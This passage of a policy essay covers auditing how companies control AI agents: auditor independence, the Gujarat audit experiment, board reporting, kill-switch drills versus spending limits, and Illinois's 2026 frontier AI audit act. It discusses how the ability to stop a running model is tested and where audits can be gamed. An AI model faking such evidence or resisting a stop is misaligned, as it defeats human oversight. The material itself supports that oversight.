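The cause determines the repair. A director who doesn't know the cause might remind everyone to act faster, which wouldn't help a supervisor who has no login.

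An owner may decide that the repair costs more than the risk justifies. That can be a sensible decision, and NIST allows for it in its playbook by asking organisations to document the risks they have accepted. The owner should sign the entry and give it an expiry date. Otherwise the next owner may inherit the risk without knowing about it.

### What an audit can't do

A consultant can't compel anyone to cooperate. The client can refuse access to the night shift, keep the supplier out of the interviews or ignore the report. The best time to deal with this is before signing the contract, which can guarantee unannounced tests, access to suppliers and a meeting with the board without the executives present. The consultant can also learn something from a client's refusal to accept these terms.

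The contract should also specify what happens if the consultant finds an immediate danger. If an emergency button is blocked, for example, the consultant should at once tell whoever can stop the robots, then the executive in charge, rather than wait three weeks for the draft report. The consultant should know beforehand whom to approach if neither acts.

The client also pays for the review, so a consultant who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be gentle. If the consultant also sells repairs, there is a reason to report more problems. US law addresses part of this conflict in financial auditing by banning auditors of listed companies from selling those companies many kinds of consulting.

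Economists including Esther Duflo tested a stronger remedy on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone, but it is good evidence that who hires auditors affects what they report.

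A company can answer all twelve questions in writing without anyone touching the system, and a competent AI model could draft the answers in a minute. The proofs in the tables are meant to be harder to fake, but they have limits too. A login list can go out of date after the day someone prints it. A drill shows that one shift could stop one version of the agent, but the supplier may update the agent the following week. Interviews don't reliably find a system that everybody has forgotten or that somebody wants to hide.

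### Reporting to the board

A company's easiest remedy is to have the auditor report to the board instead of the executive whose project is under review. Directors can order repairs that the auditor can only recommend, and the minutes will show that they knew about the problems. Some companies already have a suitable committee. Microsoft, for example, names a board committee that oversees its responsible AI policies and programmes.

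A board has little time, so it needs the few findings that would matter most in an emergency, each with its owner and deadline, and a list of the deadlines that have passed. "Eleven of twelve controls are in place" is a bad summary if the missing control is the ability to stop the agent.

Popovski thinks companies pay too much attention to the kill switch, which should be a last resort, and too little to limiting what agents can reach. He is right that a spending limit would save the wholesaler more than a faster stop. If the agent could spend only £50 a minute at night, the 47-minute stop would cost £2,350, and the company would be within its limit without training anyone. A board should still ask for the stop to be fixed, since the next fault may involve something other than money.

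### Illinois's audits from 2028

A board can decline to commission an audit, which is the main argument for requiring one by law. Illinois will be the first US state to require one for AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that earned over $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

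The Act deals with some of a consultant's problems. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe each material deviation from the Act, explain it and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

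The developer still picks the auditor and pays for the audit, as the factories did in Gujarat. It can also require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid note-taking or copying, which makes it hard to support a detailed finding later. The audit provisions set a deadline for publishing the report but not for fixing the problems it describes. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For any company large enough to need an audit, the penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

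Cooley (2026), a law firm, sees the Act as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. Whether a developer has to show that it can stop a model depends on the auditor, because the ten subjects that the Act requires a safety framework to cover don't include a means of stopping a running model. A developer could therefore pass without ever timing a stop. But the framework must explain how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control that injures someone, and a determined auditor could ask to see how the developer would end one. The auditor must also assess whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework, and can ask as part of this who is currently authorized to stop the model.

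It isn't clear who will do this work. NetChoice, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, argued that companies can't hire auditors who don't exist to apply standards that nobody has written. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, welcome the audits but agree that the Act describes "a profession that does not exist". They explain in The Korea Times (2026) that Illinois has set up no licence, register or disciplinary board. Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms. But Latham & Watkins warn that accountants may not know enough about AI safety and that AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

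The NYU centre is right that the shortage, though real, is a weak reason for dropping the duty. Firms have until 2028 to form mixed teams, and they are more likely to do so if a law guarantees them clients. The lack of standards is a serious problem for judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but it matters much less for testing a stop, because an auditor can ask the developer to halt a copy of the model and time how long that takes.

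The Act covers only the largest developers, so it doesn't apply to the wholesaler or the software firm that supplies its agent. Neither will have its stop audited unless its own board, a customer or an insurer insists.
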